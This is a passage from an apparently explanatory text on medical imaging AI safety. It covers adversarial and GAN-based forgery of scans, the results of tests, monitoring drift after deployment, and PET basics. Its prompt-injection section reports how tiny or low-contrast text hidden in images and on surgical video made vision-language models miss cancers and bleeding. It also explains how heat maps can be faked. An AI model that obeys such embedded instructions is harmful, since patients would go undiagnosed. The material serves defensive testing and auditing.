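Some researchers think clinical attacks are likely because money is at stake and defences are weak. Han and colleagues expect attackers to emerge when insurers and drug regulators start to rely on automated readings. Clusmann and colleagues describe hospitals as stressed workplaces with underfunded cybersecurity. Criminals already attack hospitals in other ways. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues note that ransomware and similar attacks compromise millions of patient records every year.

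Anyone who can change a scan has easier options than crafting an adversarial input. A criminal on the hospital network can lock every file and demand a ransom, which takes no knowledge of neural networks. An insider can edit the written report, and a fraudster can submit another patient's scan. An invisible change to the pixels achieves little if a radiologist reads the scan, because the disease, or its absence, still looks the same.

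This reply is convincing for most hospitals today, but it is weaker wherever software decides alone, as in automated insurance approval, tumour measurement in a drug trial, or a screening programme that dismisses some mammograms without a radiologist. In those settings a crude forgery might attract attention, while an invisible change alters the decision and leaves a normal-looking image on file. The reply also fails against hidden text instructions, because they are also easy to use.

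None of these studies documents an attack on a real patient's scan. The researchers made all the altered images themselves and cite only motives for an attack. In 2021, Han and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks had so far interested mainly computer scientists. Attacks may still have happened, since a successful one would look like an ordinary error by the tool, and departments rarely have a reason to compare the file with the original.

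### Manipulated mammograms

A forger can also change what the image shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms with cancer. In this type of software, one network produces fake images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which makes the fakes more convincing as training continues.

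The diagnostic model had correctly classified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. After the manipulation, its output flipped on 42 of the 44 (95.5%) and 209 of the 319 (65.5%), or 69.1% overall. These flips may not all have been mistakes, because if software has added a convincing tumour to a mammogram, a model that reports cancer has read the image correctly. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on the altered images, scored against the diagnosis the forger intended, compared with 0.82 on the real ones. Making the model less sensitive to tiny pixel changes wouldn't help against this kind of manipulation.

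Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake in two sessions. About half the images in each session were fake. Between the sessions, the specialists studied 100 real images side by side with their altered versions.

| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
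| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Experience didn't predict who would do well, and training helped only two of the five readers recognise more fakes. Even the best reader could not screen for forgeries in practice. She recognised 71% of the fakes in the first session but also called 6% of the real images fake. If one mammogram in 10,000 were a forgery, she would wrongly suspect about 600 real ones for each forgery present. The readers worked at reduced resolution and without the patient's history. Earlier mammograms would probably help, because a tumour that has vanished since the last one is suspicious.

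### Instructions hidden in images

Vision-language models can treat words inside an image as part of their instructions, a weakness that ordinary classifiers lack. Planting such words is known as prompt injection, and it needs no gradients or access to the model.

Clusmann and colleagues tested four models on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, which they placed in the text of the request, in the image itself or in the image before it. In some versions the instruction was tiny or had low contrast, so a person would easily overlook it. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed many more cancers than they did without the instruction.

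| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers when the text was hard to see as when it was large and clear. The two Claude models missed fewer cancers when the text had low contrast, perhaps because they couldn't read it. As defences, the researchers tried instructing the model to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model review the first answer. The only significant improvement was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the ethical instruction lowered the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

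Developers have since replaced all four models. In July 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues published tests of somewhat newer ones on 100 surgical video clips, with tasks such as finding a needle or a polyp. False text that stayed on screen throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50%, of o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%, and of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less accuracy than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 74% to 22%, and its answers occasionally included a warning that the text didn't fit the video. Newer models may do better, but a department would need to test them to find out.

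On ten clips with bleeding, a false statement that there was none lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On ten clips without bleeding, a false report of bleeding lowered Qwen's from 70% to 3%. Text formatted like the device information that endoscopes normally display lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 80% to 50%, as much as an obvious overlay did. Radiology images also carry printed text, so a clinician has little reason to suspect a few extra words.

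Asking the models to reason step by step, by first assessing the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood, had mixed results when the false text was on screen. Qwen improved from 42% to 67%, but o4-mini-high fell from 50% to 37%. The false text also distorted these intermediate judgements, so an attacked model's written rationale can agree with its wrong conclusion. With ten clips per condition, the exact differences between models are uncertain.

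These results matter most where a clinician uploads a scan to a general-purpose chatbot for a second opinion.

### Heat maps that change while the diagnosis stays the same

An attacker can also target the explanation. The overview *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) distinguishes attacks that alter the scan from those that alter the model during training.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays to show that a model's heat map and output can each change while the other stays nearly the same. In one experiment, they kept the models' outputs steady while moving the heat map towards a square in the top right corner, where there is no disease. The AUROC stayed at 0.88, but the maps from all seven saliency methods moved towards the square. Grad-CAM was somewhat more robust than the others. In the reverse experiment, the alterations flipped the outputs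 but barely changed the maps. For one patient, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the map highlighted much the same region.

Two physicians then saw 270 pairs of X-rays, each with one original and one altered image, and tried to pick out the altered one. The first, who had 15 years of experience, was right in 44.8% of pairs, and the second, who had two years, was right in 23.3%. The researchers conclude that the changes are hard to see and that experience may help, but the figures are poor evidence about experience. Guessing would be right in about half of the pairs, and 23.3% is so far below this that the second physician may have noticed a difference and mistaken the original for the altered image, or left many pairs unanswered.

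Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, repeated this kind of attack across eight networks, three medical datasets and ten explanation methods. Explanations were often unstable even when the change to the image was imperceptible. Some methods were consistently more robust to deliberate changes, but no method was best on every measure under ordinary disturbances such as image compression. A vendor therefore has to test against both deliberate changes and ordinary disturbances. For image classifiers in general, *eXIAA* (2025) describes a one-step attack that disrupts the explanation without access to the model's structure or weights.

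A dishonest developer could make a tool's heat map misleading without altering the scans. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) explain in *DiffGradCAM* why this is possible with Grad-CAM. The softmax function depends only on the differences between the classes' raw scores, whereas Grad-CAM explains one raw score by itself. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy", which gives a disease probability of 88%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability at 88%. If the developer trains the network so that the added amount depends on the lungs, the heat map will highlight the lungs, even though the difference of 2 came from a hospital's marker on the scan. Piland and colleagues propose calculating the map from the differences instead. An auditor could also cover the marker and run the tool again to see whether the probability changes.

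### What a robustness test involves

A robustness test measures how a tool's accuracy changes as the alterations grow. The tester runs scans with confirmed diagnoses through the tool unaltered, with ordinary noise, and with adversarial changes of several sizes. Han and colleagues used changes of up to about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The file format has to be able to store the smallest changes. A change of 0.002 is only half a step on a scale of 256 grey levels, so it is preserved only in files that store finer steps, as many medical formats do.

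The test should include ordinary noise because it is far more common than an attack. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* measured how unstable eight networks' predictions were on such images, and reports that instability can reach about 10% in some networks, even though nobody had tried to deceive them. A text-guided attack falls between noise and forgery. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that if a realistic edit changes the model's prediction but not a human's reading, the model may be relying on something other than the disease.

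If the tool has a defence, the test also needs an adaptive attack, in which the tester knows the defence and tries to get around it. Here is an invented report for a bleed detector tested at its normal threshold, with changes of up to 0.005 per pixel.

| Test on 500 scans with a bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Unaltered scans | 92% |
| Random noise | 91% |
| Image compression | 88% |
| One-step attack | 61% |
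| Iterated attack | 18% |
| Iterated attack, defence switched on | 85% |
| Adaptive attack, defence switched on | 34% |

A vendor that published only the second and sixth rows could call this tool robust. The last row applies to an attacker who has studied the product. The report should also give specificity, because an attack can cause false alarms as well as hide bleeds.

A tool sometimes does well under attack only because the attack was badly made. Sensitivity should keep falling as the permitted change to the input grows, and the iterated attack should lower it at least as much as the one-step attack. If either pattern is missing, the tester has probably missed harmful changes that someone else may find.

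These tests require the model's gradients, so normally only the vendor or a laboratory working with the vendor can run them. A hospital with a closed product can still test the effects of noise and compression on copies of old scans, if the product accepts them. It can also build adversarial images using its own model and run them through the product, as Zhang, Chao and colleagues did with the vendor's prototype. A large drop in accuracy would be a clear warning, but a small drop would not show that the product can withstand an attacker with better access. For a vision-language model, the hospital can add false printed statements to old scans and count how many answers change.

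### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The developer alters the training scans with the iterated method and trains the network to classify them correctly anyway. Training then minimises the loss on the worst change within the limit:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the change to the scan.

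The linear example shows why this can reduce accuracy. An attacker can add at most $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the weights to the sum, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Training can lower this maximum only by shrinking the weights, but a faint haze across a lung raises the score through small weights on many pixels. A model that doesn't respond to small, widespread changes may therefore also miss the haze.

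Han and colleagues measured how adversarial training affected performance on three datasets. It significantly reduced the AUROC on 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 patches from lung CTs. The reduction was smaller on the chest X-ray dataset, which was much larger. Ordinary and altered scans produce different internal values in a network, so they then gave each kind of scan its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale those values to a standard average and spread. Both kinds shared the rest of the network. With this dual batch normalisation, the researchers found no significant difference from a standard model in AUROC, sensitivity or specificity.

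This result warrants caution because the main X-ray test set had only 202 images, too few to rule out a moderate loss. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model performed comparably overall but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and atelectasis. It was also less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of the images. A more fundamental problem is that the model gets its accuracy from the layers for ordinary scans and its resistance from the layers for altered ones. A hospital's software can't simply choose the right set, because scans don't arrive labelled as ordinary or altered.

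Adversarial training also made the heat maps more plausible to radiologists. Six radiologists rated how well the heat maps pointed to the disease, on a scale from 0 to 5. For chest X-rays, the average was 0.57 for the standard model and 2.69 for the model with dual batch normalisation. These ratings don't measure faithfulness. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* cites evidence that X-ray models remain partly vulnerable to adversarial inputs after adversarial training.

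Input detection tries to recognise altered scans without changing the model. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that disturbs the scan again and measures how much the prediction changes. It needs no retraining, and the paper reports unusually high detection rates even against attackers who know the model. The paper also claims that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method. Independent teams would have to test this claim before a hospital could rely on it, because an attacker who knows the check could search for changes that also pass it.

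Adding a detector doesn't change the diagnostic model's accuracy, but the detector's false alarms make work for staff. If it wrongly flags 1% of genuine scans and one scan in 10,000 is adversarial, staff will investigate about 100 genuine scans for every real attack. As with input checks, this is bearable if a flag only means that a radiologist reads the scan without the tool.

Signed image files protect the scan on its way to the tool. The scanner calculates a short code from all the pixel values and signs it with a secret key. The tool recalculates the code and checks it against the signature. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so the check fails whether the attacker added invisible noise, a painted tumour or text. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, allows such signatures, which don't affect diagnostic accuracy.

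Compressing or resizing a scan for legitimate reasons also breaks the signature, so every system that does this has to sign the new version. Older scanners and outside clinics may not sign their images, and a department that refused all unsigned scans would turn away real patients' images. A signature also can't reveal a change made before signing or by an insider who has the key. It covers only the image, so an instruction inserted into the clinician's typed request would still reach a vision-language model.

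Without signatures, a department can do a simpler version of the same check on one suspicious output. Staff fetch the scan again from the scanner or the first archive and compare its pixels with the copy the tool received. If the two are identical, nobody altered the image after it left that source, and the tool has probably made an ordinary error. If they differ, running the tool on the original shows whether the difference affected the output. Compression alone can change an unstable tool's output, so a changed output doesn't prove an attack.

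## Detecting a decline in performance after deployment

Even without an attack, a tool can start to make more errors if the patients, scanners or software change after the vendor tests it. A single output can't show this, because a missed bleed looks the same whether the tool misses 10% of bleeds or 20%. A department needs records on many patients to notice the difference. Rotalinti (2026) treats such drift as an expected and manageable part of using clinical AI. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe the necessary monitoring as underdeveloped, and the scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* calls for more guidance on how to do it.

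### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Imaging example | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The scans (data drift) | A new CT scanner makes sharper images | May fall or stay the same |
| The link between image and disease | A haze in both lungs, which used to suggest heart failure, now often means COVID-19 | Falls for patients with that pattern |
| The prevalence | The hospital moves a bleed detector from the wards to the emergency department | Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but predictive value changes |
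| The tool | The vendor replaces the model with a new version | May rise for some patients and fall for others |

A pure change in prevalence is the only kind of change that, by definition, leaves sensitivity and specificity the same. Even then, a smaller share of positive outputs will be correct if the disease has become rarer. Real events usually combine several changes. COVID-19, for example, brought a new pattern to chest X-rays, changed what an existing pattern meant, and kept many other patients away from hospital.

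A software update can raise a diagnostic tool's average accuracy but make it worse for particular patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares an old and a new version of the commercial product Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening mammograms. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

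| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Cancers found between screenings with a score of 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| All examinations with a score of 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |

Eleven of the 737 cancers found at screening lost their top score, and both radiologists had rated three of those as at least moderately suspicious. Among the cancers found between screenings, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. A chart of the totals would have shown only a drop from 90 to 89, although the risk group had changed for nearly a quarter of these women. After an update, clinicians may therefore have to relearn which cancers a tool tends to miss.

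### Choosing a baseline and keeping a log

Monitoring starts with a baseline, a period or set of scans for which the department knows how well the tool performed. Local scans are best, since the vendor's figures may come from different kinds of patients. The baseline should cover a full year if possible, because chest infections are more common in winter and comparing January with July could raise a false alarm every year.

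A baseline that moves forward with time can hide a slow decline. If sensitivity falls by one percentage point every quarter, a comparison with the previous quarter will probably never raise an alarm, but after ten quarters the tool will have lost ten points. *AEGIS*, a monitoring framework from the Karolinska Institute (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), therefore compares each new version of a model with both the last approved version and a fixed reference from the first approval.

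The department has to log every case. A useful record includes the scanner, the protocol, the version of the tool, the score or finding, and the time the radiologist opened the output. The version number matters because an unrecorded update looks like a sudden change in the patients. The opening time shows whether the radiologist wrote the report with the tool's help.

### Comparing new scans with old ones

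Software can compare new scans with the baseline scans before anyone knows the diagnoses. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares one measurement at a time. If 40% of the baseline scans have a noise level below some value but only 15% of the new ones do, the gap at that value is 25 percentage points. The test finds the largest such gap and calculates how often chance would produce one at least as large.

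A second method, maximum mean discrepancy, compares many measurements at once. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used a network to reduce each chest X-ray to 512 numbers. The test then measures whether X-rays from the same period resemble one another more than they resemble those from the other period. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, the software shuffles all the X-rays into two random groups and recalculates the difference, perhaps 999 times. If 9 of the 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999), or 1%.

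The same tests work on the tool's outputs. If the tool gives only yes/no answers, a department can simply compare the share of scans it flags each month. Repeated testing needs a strict cut-off, because a department that tests every week at the usual 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

### How many confirmed diagnoses it takes

Measuring sensitivity requires reference diagnoses, which often come late. A second reading for a bleed may be ready the next day, but Larsen and colleagues counted breast cancers that appeared up to two years after a negative screening.

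Suppose a bleed detector had a sensitivity of 90% at the start and the department wants to know whether it has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual formula gives the number of patients with a confirmed bleed:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Among 69 bleeds, the tool should miss about 7 at the old sensitivity and about 14 at the new one, so the department would raise an alarm at 12 or more. (The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation for this rule gives a false alarm rate of 4% and a 75% chance of detection.)

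At a prevalence of 5%, it takes about 1,380 scans to find 69 bleeds, and someone has to verify every scan, including the negative ones. If staff verify only a random tenth of the scans, they need about 13,800 to find the same number of bleeds.

| Scans per month | Time needed if staff verify every scan | Time needed if they verify a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 500 | 3 months | 2.3 years |
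| 100 | 14 months | 11.5 years |

A small hospital that verifies a tenth of its scans will probably replace the tool before it has verified enough of them to detect the fall. A smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, is even harder to detect and requires about 250 confirmed bleeds, or 5,000 fully verified scans. Small hospitals that use the same version of a tool could pool their results, although the average might then hide a problem with one hospital's scanner.

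Verifying only the positive outputs saves a lot of work but can't measure sensitivity, because all missed bleeds are among the negatives. A compromise is to verify every positive output and a random tenth of the negatives, then count each missed bleed in the sample as ten. Suppose 1,000 scans contain 50 bleeds, of which the tool missed 10. There is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that the sample contains none of those 10, in which case the department would estimate the sensitivity at 100%. If the sample contains one, the estimate is 80%, and if it contains two, 67%. A single month of such results is nearly useless, so the department has to combine results over a longer period.

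A rise in false alarms is much easier to detect because healthy patients are plentiful. With the same error rates, detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% requires about 150 healthy patients. Even the hospital with 100 scans a month would see that many within two months.

### Control charts, CUSUM and the alarm

A control chart plots one figure per month against limits usually set three standard errors above and below the baseline. If the figure varies only by chance, it will nearly always stay within these limits. For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags an average of 9.25% of scans when prevalence is 5%. If it reads 500 scans a month, the limits for the monthly percentage flagged are 5.4% and 13.1%.

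If the specificity falls to 85%, the tool flags 18.75% of scans and the chart raises an alarm in the first month. If the sensitivity falls to 80%, the tool misses twice as many bleeds as before, but the share of scans it flags drops only to 8.75%, well within the chart's limits. The department therefore needs a second chart, based on confirmed bleeds.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart suits that purpose because it adds up small signs of decline instead of judging each month separately. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the department can add 6 points for each missed bleed and subtract 1 for each detected bleed, never letting the total go below zero. A miss counts for more because it is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, whereas a detection is only slightly less likely. The total tends to drift back to zero at 90% sensitivity and to climb at 80%.

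Suppose the alarm sounds at 25 points. A tool that stays at 90% causes a false alarm about once every 490 bleeds, and a fall to 80% triggers the alarm after about 49 bleeds on average. With 25 bleeds a month, that is a false alarm about every 20 months and a delay of about two months. Lowering the limit to 20 points shortens the delay to about 37 bleeds but makes false alarms twice as frequent. The better limit depends mainly on how much work an investigation takes and how much harm a missed bleed does. The department should choose the limit in advance and name the person who will investigate, so that someone acts on the alarm.

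### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

Kore and colleagues compared input monitoring with performance monitoring, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group that covered 2016 to 2020, including the first wave of COVID-19. They compared batches of 500 X-rays from different months and tracked how well a model recognised 14 findings.

The model's AUROC stayed fairly stable through the first wave of COVID-19. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift and that hospitals should monitor both.

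The stable AUROC is limited evidence that the model remained safe, and it does not establish that the drift alarm was false. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the study measured whether the model still recognised findings such as consolidation, not whether it helped doctors recognise the new disease. Software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that such labels can become less accurate when the patients change. An average over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them. When the researchers deliberately changed the mix of hospitals, the averages moved by less than 3%, and scores for single findings were more sensitive.

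They also tested how much the patient mix had to change before the combined test detected it. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The test may therefore miss a change that mainly affects older patients, who were 62% of the study population. With 500 X-rays per group, it never detected an increase in male patients, however large.

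*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that an alarm does not always mean harm. Some changes to a network's features cancel out in its final weighted sum. With two features and weights of 2 and 1, for example, raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 2 leaves the total unchanged. The researchers made such changes inside two chest X-ray models that use 1,024 features. The outputs stayed the same to more than ten decimal places, and a test on them raised no alarms, but the test on the features raised an alarm in all six experiments.

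They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. The average shift in the model's probabilities best predicted how much its probability estimates worsened, while the feature tests predicted this no better than a simple average of past results. For a loss of AUROC, however, a feature test ranked best. Neither model had met the researchers' own standard for accuracy on these images, so the exact rankings may not apply to better tools. Still, an alarm based on features alone justifies verifying some diagnoses but not switching the tool off.

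Monitoring can also miss harm, and this is most likely when the link between image and disease changes. If the same haze appears as often as before but now has a different cause, the statistics of the images and outputs stay the same, and the problem can be detected only by checking the outputs against the diagnoses. Harm to a small group can go unnoticed too. If 2% of the scans come from patients who recently had brain surgery, a tool could fail on all of them with little effect on any overall figure.

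### Documented declines

Good records of one tool declining over time are rare, partly because nobody has to report a gradual decline. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 adverse events in the FDA's database and found the system insufficient for judging AI devices, since drift doesn't count as an adverse event. Much of the published evidence therefore compares performance across machines, hospitals or versions.

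The clearest example of a change over time is in breast screening. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial tool on three years of mammograms from one UK region. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, the share of women the tool would have recalled roughly tripled, although the tool had not changed. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

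Manufacturers use different detectors and process the raw image differently before a radiologist sees it (*Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, 2025). The UK's screening programme doesn't routinely store raw images because of the cost, so a department usually can't reprocess old mammograms to match new ones. In Switzerland, Blum, Morant and colleagues tested one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three machines, using both a common threshold and a separate one for each machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The sample contained only 130 cancers, so the sensitivity estimates for each machine are imprecise.

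Extensive testing before deployment doesn't rule out a later decline in performance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, where it detected more cancers than the first human reader. When 12 sites then ran it on 9,266 new cases in a silent trial, meaning that its outputs weren't used for care, the data had shifted enough that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A silent trial lets a hospital find such a problem before it affects patients.

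The largest published drops in performance are between datasets. Four mammography systems in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* (2023) had AUROCs between about 0.53 and 0.69 on outside images, which was 0.256 to 0.361 lower than their developers had reported. These systems failed in a new setting rather than declining over time, but a hospital that changes its equipment could have the same problem.

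### Letting a language model read the reports

Radiologists already write a report on nearly every scan, and a language model can turn those reports into labels at little cost. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*. Their data covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices, and the commercial detector Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them. Experienced radiologists reviewed 200 randomly chosen flagged scans without seeing the AI's output. GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, extracted the findings from the original reports.

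The language model was 99.5% accurate. Its one error was on a report that mentioned the bleed outside the summary section the model was reading. Monitoring also showed that, after adjustment for other factors, the odds of a false alarm were nearly seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE scanners, a finding that a department could act on.

Aidoc had flagged all 200 scans as positive, so the review can't show how many bleeds it missed. The reports can also be wrong, even when information is extracted from them accurately. The reviewers found seven bleeds that Aidoc had flagged and the original radiologist had missed. A monitoring system that uses reports as the ground truth would count all seven as false alarms. In another case, the radiologist had accepted a wrong positive output, which the system would count as a correct detection.

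The second kind of error makes the method circular. If the radiologist saw the tool's output before writing the report, the report is partly a copy of the output, and agreement between them proves little. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with a bleed, the tool flags 80 and the radiologist confirms all 80. In Taib and colleagues' mammography study, readers found 71% of the cancers the tool had missed when they read alone, but 39% when they used the tool. At those rates, the radiologist would find about 14 of the 20 missed bleeds when reading alone, but about 8 when using the tool.

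| | Missed bleeds that the radiologist reports | Sensitivity calculated from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads alone | 14 of 20 | 80 / 94 = 85% |
| Radiologist sees the output first | 8 of 20 | 80 / 88 = 91% |

The true sensitivity is 80% in both rows. On the same assumptions, a fall in true sensitivity from 90% to 80% would appear in the reports as a fall from about 96% to 91%, which is half as large. If the radiologists deferred to the tool completely, it would appear to make no errors.

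A department can avoid checking the tool against reports that its output influenced by using only reports written before the radiologist opened the output. The log should therefore record when the radiologist opened it. The department can also have a radiologist who hasn't seen the output read a random sample, or wait for independent evidence such as surgery or a follow-up scan. It also needs to check the language model separately, because a new version or a new report template can change how well the model extracts findings.

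### AEGIS, a framework that turns monitoring into decisions

Most of these methods end with a number or an alarm. AEGIS, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, adds fixed rules for what to do next. It is meant for models that the developer retrains periodically. At each round, it checks whether the new version is fit for release, which leads to approval, approval with extra monitoring, review by clinicians, or rejection. It separately checks whether the version already in use is still safe, and raises an alarm if it isn't. Keeping the two checks separate allows for the worst case, in which the current version is failing and there is no acceptable replacement.

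AEGIS keeps a fixed set of test cases that is never used for training, and tests the model on each new batch of patients before adding that batch to the training data. Its drift score is the share of measurements that differ significantly from the baseline. Afdideh and colleagues tried the system on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive care records, and deliberately altered some of the batches.

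| Round | New batch | Drift score | New version's sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same hospital | 0 | 75.3% | Approval |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.41 | 80.9% | Approval with extra monitoring |
| 7 | Clean batch, but the training data contained another hospital's patients | 0 | 70.2% | Review by clinicians |
| 8 | 100 records with distorted values | 1.00 | 69.7% | Approval, with an alarm about the current version |
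| 10 | 25,000 records with false values and labels | 1.00 | 42.8% | Rejection, with an alarm about the current version |

In round 10, the AUROC was 0.912, down from 0.919 in round 9, so a department that tracked only AUROC would have seen almost no change. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but nearly all its scores had dropped below the threshold, so it missed more than half the cases.

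The table also shows how much the decisions depend on the details of the rules. The version in round 7 went to clinicians because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the fixed reference, yet the slightly worse version in round 8 was approved. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler set of rules would have sent round 8 to clinicians too.

These batches were designed to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as written, not that they catch real declines. A separate test used unaltered patients from two hospitals. With batches of 100, the drift score ranked every batch from the second hospital above every batch from the first, yet it never reached the preset limit of 0.30. It reached that limit in 11% of the second hospital's batches of 200 and in all of its batches of 500, with no false alarms. A score can therefore separate the two hospitals and still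 trigger no alert because the limit is wrong for the batch size. The score never reached 0.90, the limit for a full alarm, even for patients from the second hospital.

The imaging test used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans taken before surgery or after treatment. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines and is 1 for a perfect match. As training data accumulated, the score on the fixed cases rose from 0.646 to 0.742 by round 7, then fell to 0.698 by round 12. Between rounds 7 and 12, the score on new batches rose from 0.892 to 0.931, so a developer who checked only recent scans would not have seen that retraining had made the model worse on the fixed cases.

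AEGIS rejected every version after round 7, which is right if the hospital still treats patients like those in the fixed set. If its patients have changed permanently, the fixed set is out of date and the rejected versions may be better. The rule also made no allowance for chance variation, although scores varied widely from one patient to the next. Afdideh and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept with illustrative limits. The drift score covers only changes in the inputs. The system also depends on experts labelling each new batch reliably, which is the most expensive part of monitoring.

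### What the record says about today's patient

Monitoring measures performance across a group of past patients, so it can change how much a clinician trusts the tool in general, but it can't show whether the output for one scan is wrong. Suppose a bleed detector's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, with specificity still at 95% and prevalence at 5%. The chance that a patient with a negative output has a bleed rises from 0.55% to 1.1%. This increase would rarely change what a clinician does for one patient, but it means 50 more missed bleeds per 10,000 scans.

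The record is more useful when it is broken down into groups, such as by scanner. If false alarms are common on one scanner, a positive output for a scan from that scanner deserves more doubt than the overall figures suggest. The groups have to be large enough, though, and few departments have 69 confirmed bleeds for each scanner. To get a warning about a particular scan, a department needs a method that examines that scan, such as Fang and colleagues' five-network monitor.

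A chart with no alarm can also miss a recent fall in performance, because it is based on past cases. In the CUSUM example, the alarm comes on average 49 bleeds after the fall, by which time the tool has missed about ten of them instead of the expected five. If the scanner was upgraded yesterday, last month's results are weak evidence of how the tool performs today, and the clinician should read the scan as if the tool were new to the department.

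## Checking AI outputs in PET and SPECT imaging

Positron emission tomography (PET) and single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. For most PET scans, staff inject FDG, a radioactive form of glucose that builds up in cells that use a lot of sugar, including many cancers. In PET, each radioactive decay produces two gamma rays that travel in opposite directions, and a ring of detectors counts the pairs. SPECT tracers give off single gamma rays, which a camera records from many angles. Software then reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the counts. Tissue absorbs or deflects some of the rays before they leave the body. This loss is called attenuation, and the software usually corrects for it using a CT scan from the same session.

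The brightness of a PET image depends on the dose of tracer and the size of the patient. To compare patients, clinicians use the standardised uptake value (SUV):

$$\text{SUV} = \frac{\text{activity per ml of tissue}}{\text{injected activity}\,/\,\text{body weight in grams}}$$

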